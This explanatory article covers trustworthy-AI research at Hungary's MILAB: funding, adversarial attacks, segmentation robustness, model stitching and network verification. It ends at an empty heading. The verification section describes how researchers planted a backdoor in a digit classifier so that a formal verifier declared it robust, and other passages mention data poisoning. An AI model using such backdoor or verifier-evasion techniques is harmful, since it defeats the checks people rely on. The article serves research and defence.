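# Research on trustworthy and safe AI at Hungary's Artificial Intelligence National Laboratory (MILAB)

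## What MILAB was and where its work on trustworthy AI took place

The Artificial Intelligence National Laboratory (Mesterséges Intelligencia Nemzeti Laboratórium, MILAB) was a consortium of Hungarian universities, research institutes and public bodies that worked on artificial intelligence from 2020 to February 2026. The Institute for Computer Science and Control (SZTAKI), part of the Hungarian Research Network (HUN-REN), led the consortium. Much of MILAB's work went into applications such as medical imaging, quality control in factories and software for the Hungarian language. A smaller part concerned trustworthy AI, the European Union's term for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. Researchers in this area studied how easily someone can trick a machine-learning system into a wrong answer, whether a computer can prove that this will not happen, how people can find out what a system has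 learned, and what the law should require of such systems.

### History, money and members

Hungary started its National Laboratories Programme and set up MILAB in 2020. MILAB's large grant came later, from the EU's Recovery and Resilience Facility. *Artificial Intelligence National Laboratory*, an English fact sheet from the national research funding office (NKFIH), lists the grant as HUF 9,439,666,600 (about EUR 26 million at the November 2026 exchange rate) and the funding period as 20 September 2021 to 28 February 2026. The Rényi Institute, the mathematics institute in the consortium, received HUF 1.04 billion of this, or 11 per cent.

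An older Hungarian fact sheet, NKFIH's *Mesterséges Intelligencia Nemzeti Laboratórium*, gives an earlier end date for the funding, 31 December 2025. The later date is correct, since SZTAKI announced the end of the project on 27 February 2026. That announcement, HUN-REN SZTAKI's *Sikeresen lezárult a Mesterséges Intelligencia Nemzeti Laboratórium projekt* (2026), also gives 2022 as the start of the EU-funded phase, some months after the funding period formally began.

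The number of universities varies too. SZTAKI counted six in February 2026 without naming them, but five in HUN-REN SZTAKI's *The Hungarian Artificial Intelligence National Laboratory (MILAB) Presented Its Results* (2025). NKFIH names every member, which makes its list the safer guide. It has ten partners besides SZTAKI:

- five universities: Budapest University of Technology and Economics (BME), Eötvös Loránd University (ELTE), Semmelweis University, Széchenyi István University and the University of Szeged
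- three research institutes: the Rényi Institute, the Institute of Experimental Medicine and the Centre for Social Sciences
- two public bodies: the Special Service for National Security and Kincsinfo, a non-profit company that the Hungarian State Treasury founded.

András Benczúr, who heads the AI laboratory at SZTAKI, was the scientific director.

### The six work packages

MILAB divided its research into six work packages, each under one institution. Könyves (2023) names the leaders in the conference slides *Selected results of MILAB*, and NKFIH's fact sheet describes the tasks.

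| Work package | Institution | Leader in 2023 | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical foundations | Rényi Institute | Balázs Szegedy | Theory of deep learning, optimisation, anonymisation of data |
| Machine vision and perception | ELTE | István Csabai | Image analysis, including microscope slides of tumours |
| Language technology | University of Szeged | Richárd Farkas | Hungarian text processing, language models |
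| Healthcare | Semmelweis University | Dávid Becker | Diagnostic images, telemedicine, heart attack care |
| Sensors, IoT and telecommunications | BME | János Levendovszky | Manufacturing, logistics, networks |
| Security, privacy and infrastructure | University of Szeged | Rudolf Ferenc | Security of software and of AI models |

The other partners worked within these packages. For example, the Institute of Experimental Medicine did its neuroscience research in the mathematical foundations package, and the Centre for Social Sciences took part in three packages.

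### Where the work on trust took place

Trustworthy AI was not a package of its own, and NKFIH does not list it among the laboratory's main research areas, where the closest entry is "security and protection of personal data". But NKFIH does count "trusted AI methods" among the University of Szeged's most important research activities. Szeged brought the subject with it when its Institute of Informatics joined in May 2021. The university's announcement, *MILAB Partnership* (2021), already listed the security and privacy of neural network models as one of the institute's topics at MILAB. The technical work was therefore done mainly in the package led by Ferenc.

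Under security and privacy, one of Könyves's slides presents a test of whether neural networks can follow an indirect instruction. The network receives four small pictures in a two-by-two block. The digit in the top left corner determines which picture the network must read next: 0 to 3 means the upper right, 4 to 6 the lower left, and 7 to 9 the lower right. The test checks whether a network that does well on combinations close to its training examples can also apply the rule to others, as a person who knows the rule can. Another slide lists security problems of AI systems. The systems are hard to verify because nobody can check every possible input. An attacker can "poison" the training data by slipping in manipulated examples, or plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that stays inactive until a certain input triggers it. Könyves cited a paper by Dániel Zombori and colleagues on this slide.

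Researchers in other packages worked on related questions. At the Rényi Institute, mathematicians studied why very large networks often work well on new data. As a model grows, its error on new data often falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. Classical statistics predicts instead that a model with too many adjustable constants will fit its training examples and fail elsewhere. This work bears on trust only indirectly, since it concerns average performance and an attacker looks for the worst case. The language researchers dealt with factual errors and hallucination, the production of fluent but false statements. One of their responses was a collection of about 10,000 questions and answers on Hungarian Wikipedia articles. A chatbot built on such material can show its user the passage each answer is based on.

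The legal work took place at the Centre for Social Sciences, now part of ELTE. It focused on the EU's legal framework and on threats to fundamental rights, according to the Centre's *MILAB TK Project of the Artificial Intelligence National Laboratory Successfully Concluded* (2026). Within MILAB, the Centre produced more work in text mining and data collection than in law.

This work was a modest share of what MILAB did. SZTAKI's closing press release lists the results it considered most useful to industry and society: digitised pension records for the State Treasury, robotics with Bosch, forecasts for the electricity grid, radio networks with Ericsson and Nokia, quality control at Audi, and diagnostic tools for two medical centres. The list does not include robustness, explanation or verification. HUN-REN SZTAKI's *Artificial Intelligence National Laboratory project concludes with conference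 presentations* does record a final session on AI and security at the closing conference, which covered autonomous vehicles and the risks of the technology. An institute has reasons to feature working products rather than theorems and attacks in a press release, so the omission is weak evidence about the quality of the research and better evidence about what the laboratory's managers and funders wanted the public to see.

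### Which research counts as MILAB research

MILAB had no separate programme for trustworthy AI, so there is no official list of its papers on the subject. In practice, research counts as MILAB's if the funding credit in the publication or on its project page gives either the EU grant number, RRF-2.3.1-21-2022-00004, or the name of the earlier national programme. In MILAB's online collection of official publications, the older credit acknowledges support from the Ministry of Innovation and the research office "within the framework of the Artificial Intelligence National Laboratory Program".

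Most authors also had other funders, so a credit means that MILAB paid for part of the work, and the same paper may appear among the results of several grants. The test applies to publications rather than people, so a post at a partner institution does not make everything its holder writes MILAB research.

The official descriptions name the package leaders and few others. These are the researchers whose subjects lie closest to trustworthy AI at the partner institutions:

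- Márk Jelasity (Szeged) works on attacks against neural networks and on comparing what different networks have learned.
- Balázs Bánhelyi (Szeged) works on numerical methods with guaranteed error bounds, which are useful for proofs about networks.
- Tibor Csendes (Szeged) works on optimisation and on interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers.
- Attila Szász (Szeged) studies verifiers, programs that try to prove that a network has a stated property.
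- Dániel Zombori (Szeged) studies how to deceive such verifiers.
- Gergely Ács (BME) works on privacy and security in machine learning.
- Kitti Mezei (Centre for Social Sciences) is a lawyer who writes on cybercrime and the regulation of AI.
- Márton Varju (Centre for Social Sciences) is a specialist in EU law.

Four of the eight (Zombori, Bánhelyi, Csendes and Jelasity) and one other colleague wrote the paper that Könyves cites. For the other four, and for Ács in particular, the link to MILAB has to be established from the credit on each publication.

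### What followed the closure

On 22 December 2025, two months before MILAB ended, the government opened a HUF 20 billion call for "mission-driven" national laboratories. NKFIH's *Misszióvezérelt Nemzeti Laboratóriumok továbbfejlesztése* (2025) allowed only single institutions to apply, for HUF 1 to 4 billion each over three to four years. A second consortium like MILAB, with eleven members and more than HUF 9 billion in funding, would have exceeded both limits.

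The call also changed what research had to deliver. László Bódis, then deputy state secretary for innovation, said at MILAB's closing conference that each project had to address a defined social problem and bring at least one technology closer to the market. The call listed artificial intelligence as a priority area under new applications. It placed reliability and safety under autonomous systems, where NKFIH asked for machines that industry or public services could use immediately. Basic research remained eligible, but a proposal to find faults in existing neural networks would have had to lead to a product.

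Bódis reported 48 applications, 14 of them on uses of AI. By the time of the decision there were 30, probably because of the application procedure. NKFIH's *Further development of mission-driven national laboratories* (2025) explains that applicants needed the ministry's approval before they could submit a full application. On 28 August 2026, Ancsy reported in *Tanács Zoltán* (2026) that 14 projects received HUF 20.92 billion, out of HUF 76.56 billion requested. The science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, gave examples that included AI in medicine, humanoid robots for rehabilitation and industry, and space technology, but he mentioned no project on attacks against neural networks or on their verification.

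SZTAKI coordinates a new laboratory, Cooperative and Robust Autonomous Mobile Systems (CoRAMS), that takes up part of the subject. Oláh (2026) reported in *Kétmilliárdos magyar csúcsprojekt indult* that it began in October 2026 with HUF 2 billion for three years to study how robots, drones and self-driving vehicles can work together safely. In November 2026, HUN-REN SZTAKI (2026) named validation, the explainability of AI decisions and preparation for certification as the laboratory's three priorities. These are close to the concerns of MILAB's researchers on trust, but CoRAMS deals with whole machines that move among people, while the Szeged group mostly studied the neural network by itself, as a mathematical function that someone can attack or prove things about.

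### Neural networks and adversarial perturbations

A program might sort photographs by whether they show a cat, a dog or a car. It uses a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable constants called weights. The network receives a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, which give the brightness of red, green and blue at every pixel. These numbers pass through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple rule to every sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The last layer gives a score for each class label ("cat", "dog" and "car"), and the program reports the label with the highest score.

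A computer sets the weights by training the network on many photographs that people have already labelled. It measures the network's error with a formula called the loss, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. After many repetitions, the network labels most new photographs correctly.

An attacker can reverse this procedure by keeping the weights fixed and moving the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the loss. The result is an adversarial perturbation, a very small change to an input that makes the model give a wrong output. If x is the photograph, y is its correct label and ε is the largest change allowed to any one number, the attacker looks for a change δ, with no entry larger than ε in either direction, such that the network gives x + δ a label other than y. Experiments often use ε = 8/255, which lets each brightness value move by at most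 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, and a person still sees the same cat in the photograph.

A simplified calculation shows why such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose that the lead of "cat" over "dog" is a weighted sum of the image's 150,528 numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker lowers each number that has a positive weight by 8/255, about 0.031, and raises each number that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every change reduces the lead, by a total of 0.031 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 47. Random noise of the same strength raises the lead at some pixels and lowers it at others, so the effects nearly cancel and the lead typically shifts by about 0.12. Real networks are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes in the input much as a single weighted sum would. This is why a network can cope well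 with grainy photographs and still fail on a perturbation computed for it.

A network is robust at a photograph if it labels the photograph correctly under every change within the limit. One successful attack disproves robustness, but a failed attack does not prove it, because the attacker may have searched badly. Certainty requires a proof, which a verifier is meant to provide.

The usual defence is adversarial training. At each step the computer first attacks the current network, searching for the perturbation within the limit that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed photographs, with their correct labels. In symbols, training looks for weights θ that minimise the average over the training examples of

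max L(θ, x + δ, y), where δ ranges over all changes within the limit,

and L is the loss. The computer can only approximate the inner maximum, usually with a handful of small moves, and each move requires another pass through the network. Training therefore takes several times as long. The finished network usually makes more mistakes on ordinary photographs than one with standard training, and its resistance holds best for the kind and size of change that it met in training. A network trained against changes of 8/255 may still fail at 16/255, or when someone rotates the picture.

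## Robustness and explainability: attacking networks and comparing what they learn

### What robustness means and what an attack can measure

The definition of robustness can be written as a formula. If f(x) is the label that a network gives to a photograph x, and y is the correct label, the network is robust at x when

f(x + δ) = y for every change δ within the limit ε.

The definition includes δ = 0, so a network that mislabels the original photograph is not robust there. Robust accuracy is the share of test photographs at which the network is robust.

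Nobody can measure robust accuracy by trying every change. With ε = 8/255, each of the 150,528 numbers in a small colour photograph can take up to 17 values, which allows as many as 17^150,528 different pictures. Researchers therefore run attacks and count how often the network fails. If an attack fools a network on 400 of 1,000 test photographs, its robust accuracy is at most 60 per cent. If a second attack fools it on another 150, the upper bound drops to 45 per cent. The bound stays there if a third attack finds nothing new, but a fourth might still lower it.

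### Testing defences for image segmentation

MILAB helped fund a large University of Szeged test of published defences for semantic segmentation networks, which give every pixel of an image a label such as "road", "person" or "bird". By 2023 several groups had released segmentation networks that seemed robust and were about as accurate on ordinary images as undefended networks. The Szeged researchers doubted this, because in image classification a gain in robustness usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

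Segmentation is harder to attack than classification because a single perturbation has to change the labels of 100,000 pixels or more. The standard attack does this badly. It moves the image in the direction that raises the total loss fastest, but Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) showed in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* that the pixels with the most influence on this direction are those the network already gets wrong. The attack therefore uses up the small change it is allowed to make on pixels where it has already succeeded. Croce and colleagues designed attacks that give such pixels little or no weight.

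In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) combined four attacks from that group with four from other researchers and two of their own. Six of the ten look for the most damaging change within the limit of 8/255. The other four look for the smallest change that does a set amount of damage, and the researchers cut any larger change back to 8/255. They ran all ten attacks on every test image and kept the most damaging result.

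The Szeged group tested 22 adversarially trained models. The original developers had published ten of them. The group trained the other 12 itself, partly because the developers of one method, SegPGD-AT, had not released their models, and partly to see what happens when a network trains only on perturbed images. Earlier methods such as DDC-AT, which Xiaogang Xu and colleagues presented in 2021, had used half perturbed and half ordinary images.

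The table gives results on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Pixel accuracy is the percentage of pixels with the correct label. All rows except the last use PSPNet, a common network design. For the last, the developers chose a newer design.

| Training | All pixels, original images | All pixels, under attack | Objects only, original images | Objects only, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
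| Ordinary | 91.9 | 0.0 | 87.6 | 0.0 |
| DDC-AT, half perturbed | 91.4 | 0.0 | 87.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD-AT, half perturbed | 91.2 | 0.5 | 86.7 | 0.0 |
| PGD-AT, all perturbed | 79.3 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 8.2 |
| SegPGD-AT, half perturbed | 88.2 | 0.2 | 67.3 | 0.0 |
| SegPGD-AT, all perturbed | 79.1 | 46.2 | 38.5 | 9.1 |
| Croce and colleagues, larger model | 93.1 | 70.6 | 88.5 | 55.5 |

DDC-AT gave no protection. Every model trained on an equal mix of perturbed and unperturbed images scored close to zero, both on PASCAL VOC and on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. Models trained only on perturbed images scored between 39 and 48 per cent on PASCAL VOC across two network designs. Comparing the two PGD-AT rows is especially informative because the Szeged group copied the original training settings and changed only the share of perturbed images.

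The 39 to 48 per cent overstates the models' robustness, because those trained only on perturbed images had mostly learned to recognise the background and keep labelling it correctly under attack. Background makes up 74 per cent of the pixels in these test images, so a program that called every pixel "background" would score about 74 per cent under any attack. On the objects themselves, the models trained only on perturbed images labelled about 40 per cent of pixels correctly before the attack and 8 to 9 per cent after it.

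The results also show that testing with only a weak attack can make a vulnerable model look robust. One DDC-AT model scored about 50 per cent on unaltered Cityscapes images by one of the study's overlap measures. The weakest of the ten attacks reduced the score to 45 per cent, the strongest single attack reduced it to below 1 per cent, and the ten together reduced it to 0.02 per cent.

An earlier preprint, *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Halmosi and Jelasity, 2023), attributed the failure to DDC-AT only obscuring the network's gradients, which an attacker uses to decide which way to change each pixel. Training can make these gradients misleading, so that simple attacks fail even though equally small perturbations can still cause errors. Halmosi and Jelasity got around this by also attacking the values that an inner layer computes before the network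 assigns labels.

The Szeged group processed images somewhat differently from the original developers, who had, for example, averaged predictions over overlapping tiles. This difference cannot explain a fall from 91 per cent to zero, and Halmosi and colleagues reproduced the published scores when they followed the original procedures. Croce and colleagues independently reduced DDC-AT's score to 0.0 per cent at 8/255, and to 0.2 per cent at 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit.

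### How an average can hide small objects

The models from Croce and colleagues were clearly the best of the 22, and the Szeged criticism of them is about how to score them. Besides pixel accuracy, researchers measure overlap. For a class such as "bird", this is the number of pixels that the network correctly labels "bird", divided by the number that are bird, are labelled "bird", or both. A perfect match gives 100 per cent.

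Overlap can be averaged over a test set by class or by image. The usual method, by class, pools the pixels from all images, computes one overlap score for each class, and averages over the classes. Averaging by image computes the overlap separately in each image and then averages those scores.

Suppose ten photographs each contain one bird. The bird fills 90,000 pixels in one photograph and 1,000 in each of the other nine. Under attack, the network misses the edge of the large bird but still finds 81,000 of its pixels, and it misses the nine small birds completely. It labels no other pixels "bird".

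- By class, the score is 81,000 / (90,000 + 9,000), or about 82 per cent.
- By image, the score is (90 + 9 × 0) / 10, or 9 per cent.

If each photograph has 200,000 pixels and the background is correct, pixel accuracy is still 99 per cent even though nine of the ten birds are missing.

The smaller of the two models from Croce and colleagues showed a similar pattern. Under attack, its overlap by class fell from 72 to 33 per cent, but its overlap by image fell from 74 to 13 per cent. The best model trained on SegPGD perturbations alone also scored 13 per cent by image, although the two models' scores by class were very different. Halmosi and colleagues suggest that the model is robust on large objects but not on small ones. The example pictures in their paper fit this explanation, with small birds disappearing from the predicted labels while a large one mostly remains. They did not test the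 explanation separately, for instance by sorting objects by size.

The right average depends on the purpose. The score by image gives a bird of 50 pixels as much weight as one that fills the frame. That may be too strict for mapping land use from the air, but it is a much better measure for a car that must notice a distant pedestrian.

### Later work on robust segmentation

The scores from 2024 describe models that were at least a year old, and segmentation methods have changed since. The disagreement with the developers of the best models is smaller than it first seems. Croce and colleagues report 71.7 per cent robust pixel accuracy for their smaller model at 8/255, and the Szeged attacks left the larger one at 70.6 per cent. Croce and colleagues compute overlap by class, as is usual in the field, and get 34.6 per cent. In their tests, raising the perturbation limit to 12/255 reduces pixel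 accuracy to 28.1 per cent and overlap to 5.5 per cent.

Their main contribution to training was to start with a network that was already robust at classifying photographs and adapt it to segmentation, which cut training time by up to a factor of six.

Segmentation methods remain easy to break. In *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a comparison of many methods, one strong attack at 8/255 reduced the overlap of almost all of them to nearly zero. Developers of new defences do not always test them as hard as the Szeged group recommended. In *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026), Song, Zhou and colleagues trained networks against an attack that starts with the pixels the network is least sure of and then spreads to the others. Their best PASCAL VOC model had an overlap of 71.5 per cent on ordinary images, 39.9 per cent against a 10-step attack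 and 26.6 per cent against the same attack with 20 steps.

A score that falls by a third when the attacker doubles the number of steps would probably fall further with more steps. The Szeged group's attacks used 200. Song and colleagues also train on a combination of ordinary and perturbed images, and networks given this kind of training showed no robustness in the Szeged tests. Their method may be better than its rivals, since it beats them under equal conditions, but its true robustness could be far below 26.6 per cent.

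Other researchers have studied sparse attacks, which alter only a small number of pixels. *SegPAR* (2026) reports that adversarial training, including DDC-AT, protects well against them on the large images of Cityscapes but hardly at all on the smaller images of PASCAL VOC. The Cityscapes result does not overturn the earlier finding about DDC-AT, which concerned attacks that can change every pixel slightly.

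### Malware detection on small devices

Another MILAB project dealt with attackers who want to get malicious software past a detector. Its page on science-cloud.hu, *Robusztus malware detekció gépi tanulással (MILAB)*, lists three aims. The first is a detector small enough for devices with little memory and computing power, such as networked sensors. The second is resistance to evasion, where someone alters a malicious program until the detector accepts it. The third is to find and reduce leaks of training data, since a detector can reveal something about the possibly sensitive collection of malware it learned from.

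The definition of robustness needs some adjustment for malicious programs. An attacker can change any pixel in a photograph, but a malicious program must still run and do its damage after it is altered. A limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value has no clear equivalent for program code, so researchers have to decide which changes to allow. The aims may also conflict, because adversarial training tends to work better with larger networks, which don't fit on a small device. The project page names no researchers and reports no results, so it is evidence only of what MILAB intended.

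### Explaining a decision and studying what a network has learned

Explainability is the degree to which people can find out why a model gave an output, or what it has learned. A program might explain a single output by highlighting the pixels that counted most towards the label "tumour" in a patient's scan. To see what a network has learned, researchers study its representations of many inputs, which are the numbers that its inner layers compute for each input.

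MILAB's best documented papers in this area study representations, specifically whether two networks that do the same job have learned the same thing. None of them offers a tool for explaining individual decisions, but the question matters for explainability because an account of how one network works internally is much more useful if it also applies to others.

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues at the Rényi Institute studied this question in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) by joining halves of different networks. Their paper credits the earlier national programme for MILAB. They took two networks of the same design, A and B, trained on the same task from different random starting weights. They cut both after the same layer and fed the output of A's first half into B's second half. The halves produce nonsense when connected directly, because each network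 arranges its numbers differently. For example, A's first number might rise with fur and its second with wheels, while B has them in the opposite order and at twice the scale.

The researchers therefore placed a simple translation step, the stitching layer, between the halves. It can only compute weighted sums of A's numbers and add constants, which is enough to swap and rescale them but not to recognise a cat. They kept both halves unchanged and adjusted only this layer until the joined network did the task as well as possible. If the joined network is nearly as accurate as B, A's representation contains the information B's second half needs, in a form that a simple translation can convert for it.

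In tests on three designs of image network, the joined networks often matched the original accuracy, and the worst case reached 80 per cent of it. Csiszárik and colleagues note that this result is a lower bound, because the computer may have missed a better translation. They also found that a popular statistical measure of similarity can mislead. In one test they lowered it to below 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the network's accuracy hardly changed.

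### Do robust networks learn something different?

In *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations* (2023), Balogh and Jelasity at Szeged used stitching to compare networks trained with and without adversarial training. Their main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They joined networks at eight depths and measured accuracy both on ordinary images and under a strong set of attacks.

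Robust and non-robust networks could be joined at any depth and still work on ordinary images. Under attack, most of these combinations failed, even when the researchers trained the stitching layer on perturbed images. Two robust networks could be joined and stay robust. When the first part of a robust network was joined to the last part of a non-robust one, the result was not robust at most depths. However, the last few layers of a robust network could be replaced with those of a non-robust one with little harm.

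Balogh and Jelasity think this is because the last layers do much the same thing in any classifier. By that point, the network has grouped pictures of the same class into clusters and only has to label them. To support this, they showed that they could replace the last layers of a CIFAR-10 network with those of a network that classifies pictures of house numbers, also into ten classes. The largest differences between robust and non-robust networks seem to be in the middle layers.

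The researchers also found that a small adjustment in one place can undo much of the robustness a network gains from adversarial training. They cut a robust network, rejoined it with a stitching layer, and trained only that layer for accuracy on ordinary pictures. Accuracy rose, but much of the robustness disappeared.

The same two researchers later found a serious weakness in the method. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), they tested whether it rates each layer of a single network as most similar to itself, as any measure of similarity should. Stitching layers trained for accuracy on the task passed in only 64 per cent of cases for one common design and 24 per cent for another. The cause resembles an adversarial attack, in that training pushes the stitching layer to produce numbers that the second half would never normally receive but that still lead to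 the right labels. High accuracy is then a sign that the second half can be steered, and is only weak evidence that the two representations are alike.

Balogh and Jelasity instead recommend direct matching, where the stitching layer has to reproduce the numbers the second network would compute at that point. This passed the test every time. It did less well at identifying corresponding layers in separately trained networks, with 66 per cent for the first design and 12 per cent for the second, a transformer (the type of network used in today's language models).

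The correction greatly weakens the 2023 claim that robust and non-robust networks are compatible on ordinary pictures. The finding that robustness is lost under attack still stands, because if even a method that joins networks too easily fails to join two of them, that is good evidence that they differ.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), at Linköping University in Sweden, reached a similar view with a different method in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the first network's early layers responded almost exactly as they did to a real picture. They then trained the stitching layer on these artificial inputs and tested the joined network on real ones. If the second network ignores the same details as the first, it responds to the artificial input as it does to the real picture, and the stitching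 layer learns a useful translation. Otherwise the training signal is close to meaningless and the joined network fails.

By this stricter test, robust and non-robust networks were less alike than the 2023 paper had suggested, and pairs of robust networks were more alike than any other kind of pair. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed true measure of similarity to check theirs against. If the pattern holds, an explanation of what one robust network has learned is more likely to apply to another robust network than to a non-robust one.

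## Verification: what a proof about a neural network does and does not guarantee

### The verification problem

Failed attacks cannot prove that a network is robust, so a verifier looks for a proof that covers every permitted change at once. Let s_k(x) be the score that the network gives to label k for the photograph x. If y is the correct label, the verifier has to prove that

s_y(x + δ) > s_j(x + δ) for every other label j and every change δ within the limit ε.

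Researchers usually check robustness separately for each photograph in a test set. Successful attacks then give an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy, and proofs give a lower bound. If attacks fool a network on 45 of 100 photographs and a verifier proves it robust on 40 others, its robust accuracy on the set is between 40 and 55 per cent.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property to be true, and complete if it proves every property that is true. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "not proved" is sound and one that always answers "proved" is complete. Some verifiers are both in theory, but they can be very slow. The problem is NP-complete for common types of network, so no known method solves every case quickly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical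 limit for current verifiers at a few million neurons, the units that each compute one weighted sum.

### Interval bound propagation

Many faster verifiers give up completeness and use interval bound propagation, which computes a range for every number in the network, layer by layer. For example, a tiny network might have two inputs, a between 1 and 2 and b between 3 and 4, and output the correct label's score minus the score of the only other label.

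1. One neuron computes p = a + b. The smallest possible value is 1 + 3 = 4 and the largest is 2 + 4 = 6, so p lies in [4, 6].
2. Another neuron computes q = a + 2b, which lies between 1 + 6 = 7 and 2 + 8 = 10, so in [7, 10].
3. The network replaces negative values with zero. Neither range includes any, so both stay the same.
4. The output is q − p. Its lower bound is the smallest q minus the largest p, 7 − 6 = 1, and its upper bound is 10 − 4 = 6.

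The lead is at least 1 for every permitted input, which proves that the correct label always wins.

The true range is much narrower, because q − p equals b, which lies between 3 and 4. The method allows q = 7 and p = 6 to occur together, although q = 7 requires a = 1 and p = 6 requires a = 2. If the network subtracted another 2 from its output, the true lead would lie between 1 and 2, but the computed range would be [−1, 4] and the proof would fail. Interval bound propagation is therefore sound but not complete.

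### Rounding errors inside a complete verifier

The arithmetic above is exact, but computers round. Double precision, a common 64-bit format, keeps 53 binary digits of a number, or about 16 decimal digits, and rounds off the rest. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of 10^20 + 2020 − 10^20. Computed from left to right, the result is 0, because adding 2020 is too small a change to alter the stored value of 10^20. Cancelling the two 10^20 terms first gives the correct answer, 2020.

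This paper, which Könyves cited in the MILAB slides, credits the earlier national programme. The Szeged group attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns the robustness question into a system of linear equations and inequalities and passes it to a general-purpose solver. The answer is exact in theory, but the solver works in double precision and rearranges calculations to save time, often by methods that its developer does not publish.

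The researchers first built a tiny artificial network that they knew was not robust. They ran MIPVerify on 8,500 variants with three solvers, and it classified every one as robust.

They then altered a network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images. The altered network worked normally unless the top left pixel was brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, in which case it output the next digit, such as 4 for an image of a 3. That pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the alteration. The verification allowed changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, which is always enough to trigger the fault, so MIPVerify should have found a harmful change for 100 per cent of the test images. It found one for 4.38 per cent, the same figure as for the original network.

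Zombori and colleagues also found a simple defence, changing every weight at random by a tiny amount before verification. With changes of up to one part in a billion, accuracy stayed at 98.11 per cent. Such a change permanently disables the hidden fault in about half of all cases. In a case where the fault survived, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3 per cent of the test images. The group expected other numerical attacks to get past this defence. They concluded that a reliable verifier has to allow for every order in which the network might carry out its additions.

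The altered network's fault would be present even if the network were computed with exact numbers, so MIPVerify's mistake did not depend on how the network ran in practice. The verifier therefore lacked theoretical soundness, which requires its proofs to hold for that exact computation.

### Tighter bounds

Interval methods can avoid this kind of mistake. If the computer always rounds the lower end of a range down and the upper end up, the exact value stays inside. Their weakness is that they overestimate the range, and the overestimation grows with every layer. *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* (Szász and Bánhelyi, 2024), which received funding from MILAB's EU grant, compares three ways to reduce it.

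The most effective method was to store a formula for each neuron instead of only a range. In the tiny network, the computer would record q as a + 2b and p as a + b, then subtract p from q to get b, with the correct range of 3 to 4.

The rule that replaces negative values with zero causes difficulty when a neuron's range [l, u] includes both negative and positive values, because no single formula of this kind describes the result. The method then multiplies the neuron's formula by λ = u/(u − l) and adds a new variable that can take any value from 0 to λ|l|. For the range [−1, 3], λ is 0.75 and the new variable lies between 0 and 0.75. An input of 3 then gives values from 2.25 to 3, which include the correct result, 3. An input of −1 gives values from −0.75 to 0, which include the correct result, 0.

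Szász and Bánhelyi tested six published networks with input ranges 0.02 wide. On average, plain intervals gave output ranges about 210 wide, and the formulas gave ranges 0.41 wide, about 510 times narrower. Most of this difference comes from one large network, whose range shrank from 1,089 to 1.2. The smallest network's range became about eight times narrower. Each evaluation with the formulas took less than 0.005 seconds on a graphics processor.

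The formulas also gave narrower ranges for two networks with adversarial training than for a network of the same size without it. Narrower ranges make a proof more likely, but the paper reports only the ranges' widths and the running times, not how many more images the method could prove robust.

### Why a correct proof can fail on a real computer

Sound bounds contain the exact result of a calculation. At the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argued that this guarantee does not protect users of real systems, because no real system computes the exact result.

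Their argument starts from the fact that rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In double precision, a computer can store 2^53 (about 9 quadrillion) and 2^53 + 2, but not 2^53 + 1. The standard rule rounds a result exactly halfway between two storable numbers to the one whose last stored binary digit is 0, which here is 2^53. Adding 1 to 2^53 therefore gives 2^53, and so does adding 1 again. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and 2^53 + 2 needs no rounding.

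The slides in Szász (2025), *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, compare the three ways of grouping this sum.

| Order of addition | Result in double precision | Exact sum | Interval that a verifier computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | [2^53, 2^53 + 4] |
| (1 + 2^53) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | [2^53, 2^53 + 4] |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | 2^53 + 2 | [2^53 + 2, 2^53 + 2] |

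The next premise is that deployed systems vary the order of additions. A neuron may add up thousands of products, and a graphics processor divides this work among many small units and combines their partial sums. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "implementation gap" for the difference between the network that a verifier analyses and the program that runs. Verifiers usually read a network from a file in the standard ONNX format, which does not specify the order of every operation. Some software chooses between several algorithms for the same layer while the network is running.

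Bounds computed in one order can exclude the result of another. In the first row of the table, 2^53 + 1 falls between two available numbers, so the verifier records the interval [2^53, 2^53 + 2]. It then adds 1 to both ends and rounds outwards, which gives [2^53, 2^53 + 4]. In the last row every step is exact, so the interval is the single value 2^53 + 2. That interval is correct for the exact sum, but a computer that adds in either of the other orders gets 2^53, which lies outside it.

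A verifier can therefore be theoretically sound without being practically sound, which means sound for the outputs the network gives on the hardware and software where it runs. The wider interval in the table happens to contain all three results, but a verifier cannot find the widest interval by trying every order, because there are too many. There are three ways to add three numbers in pairs, and more than 34 million ways to add ten.

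### Testing eight verifiers

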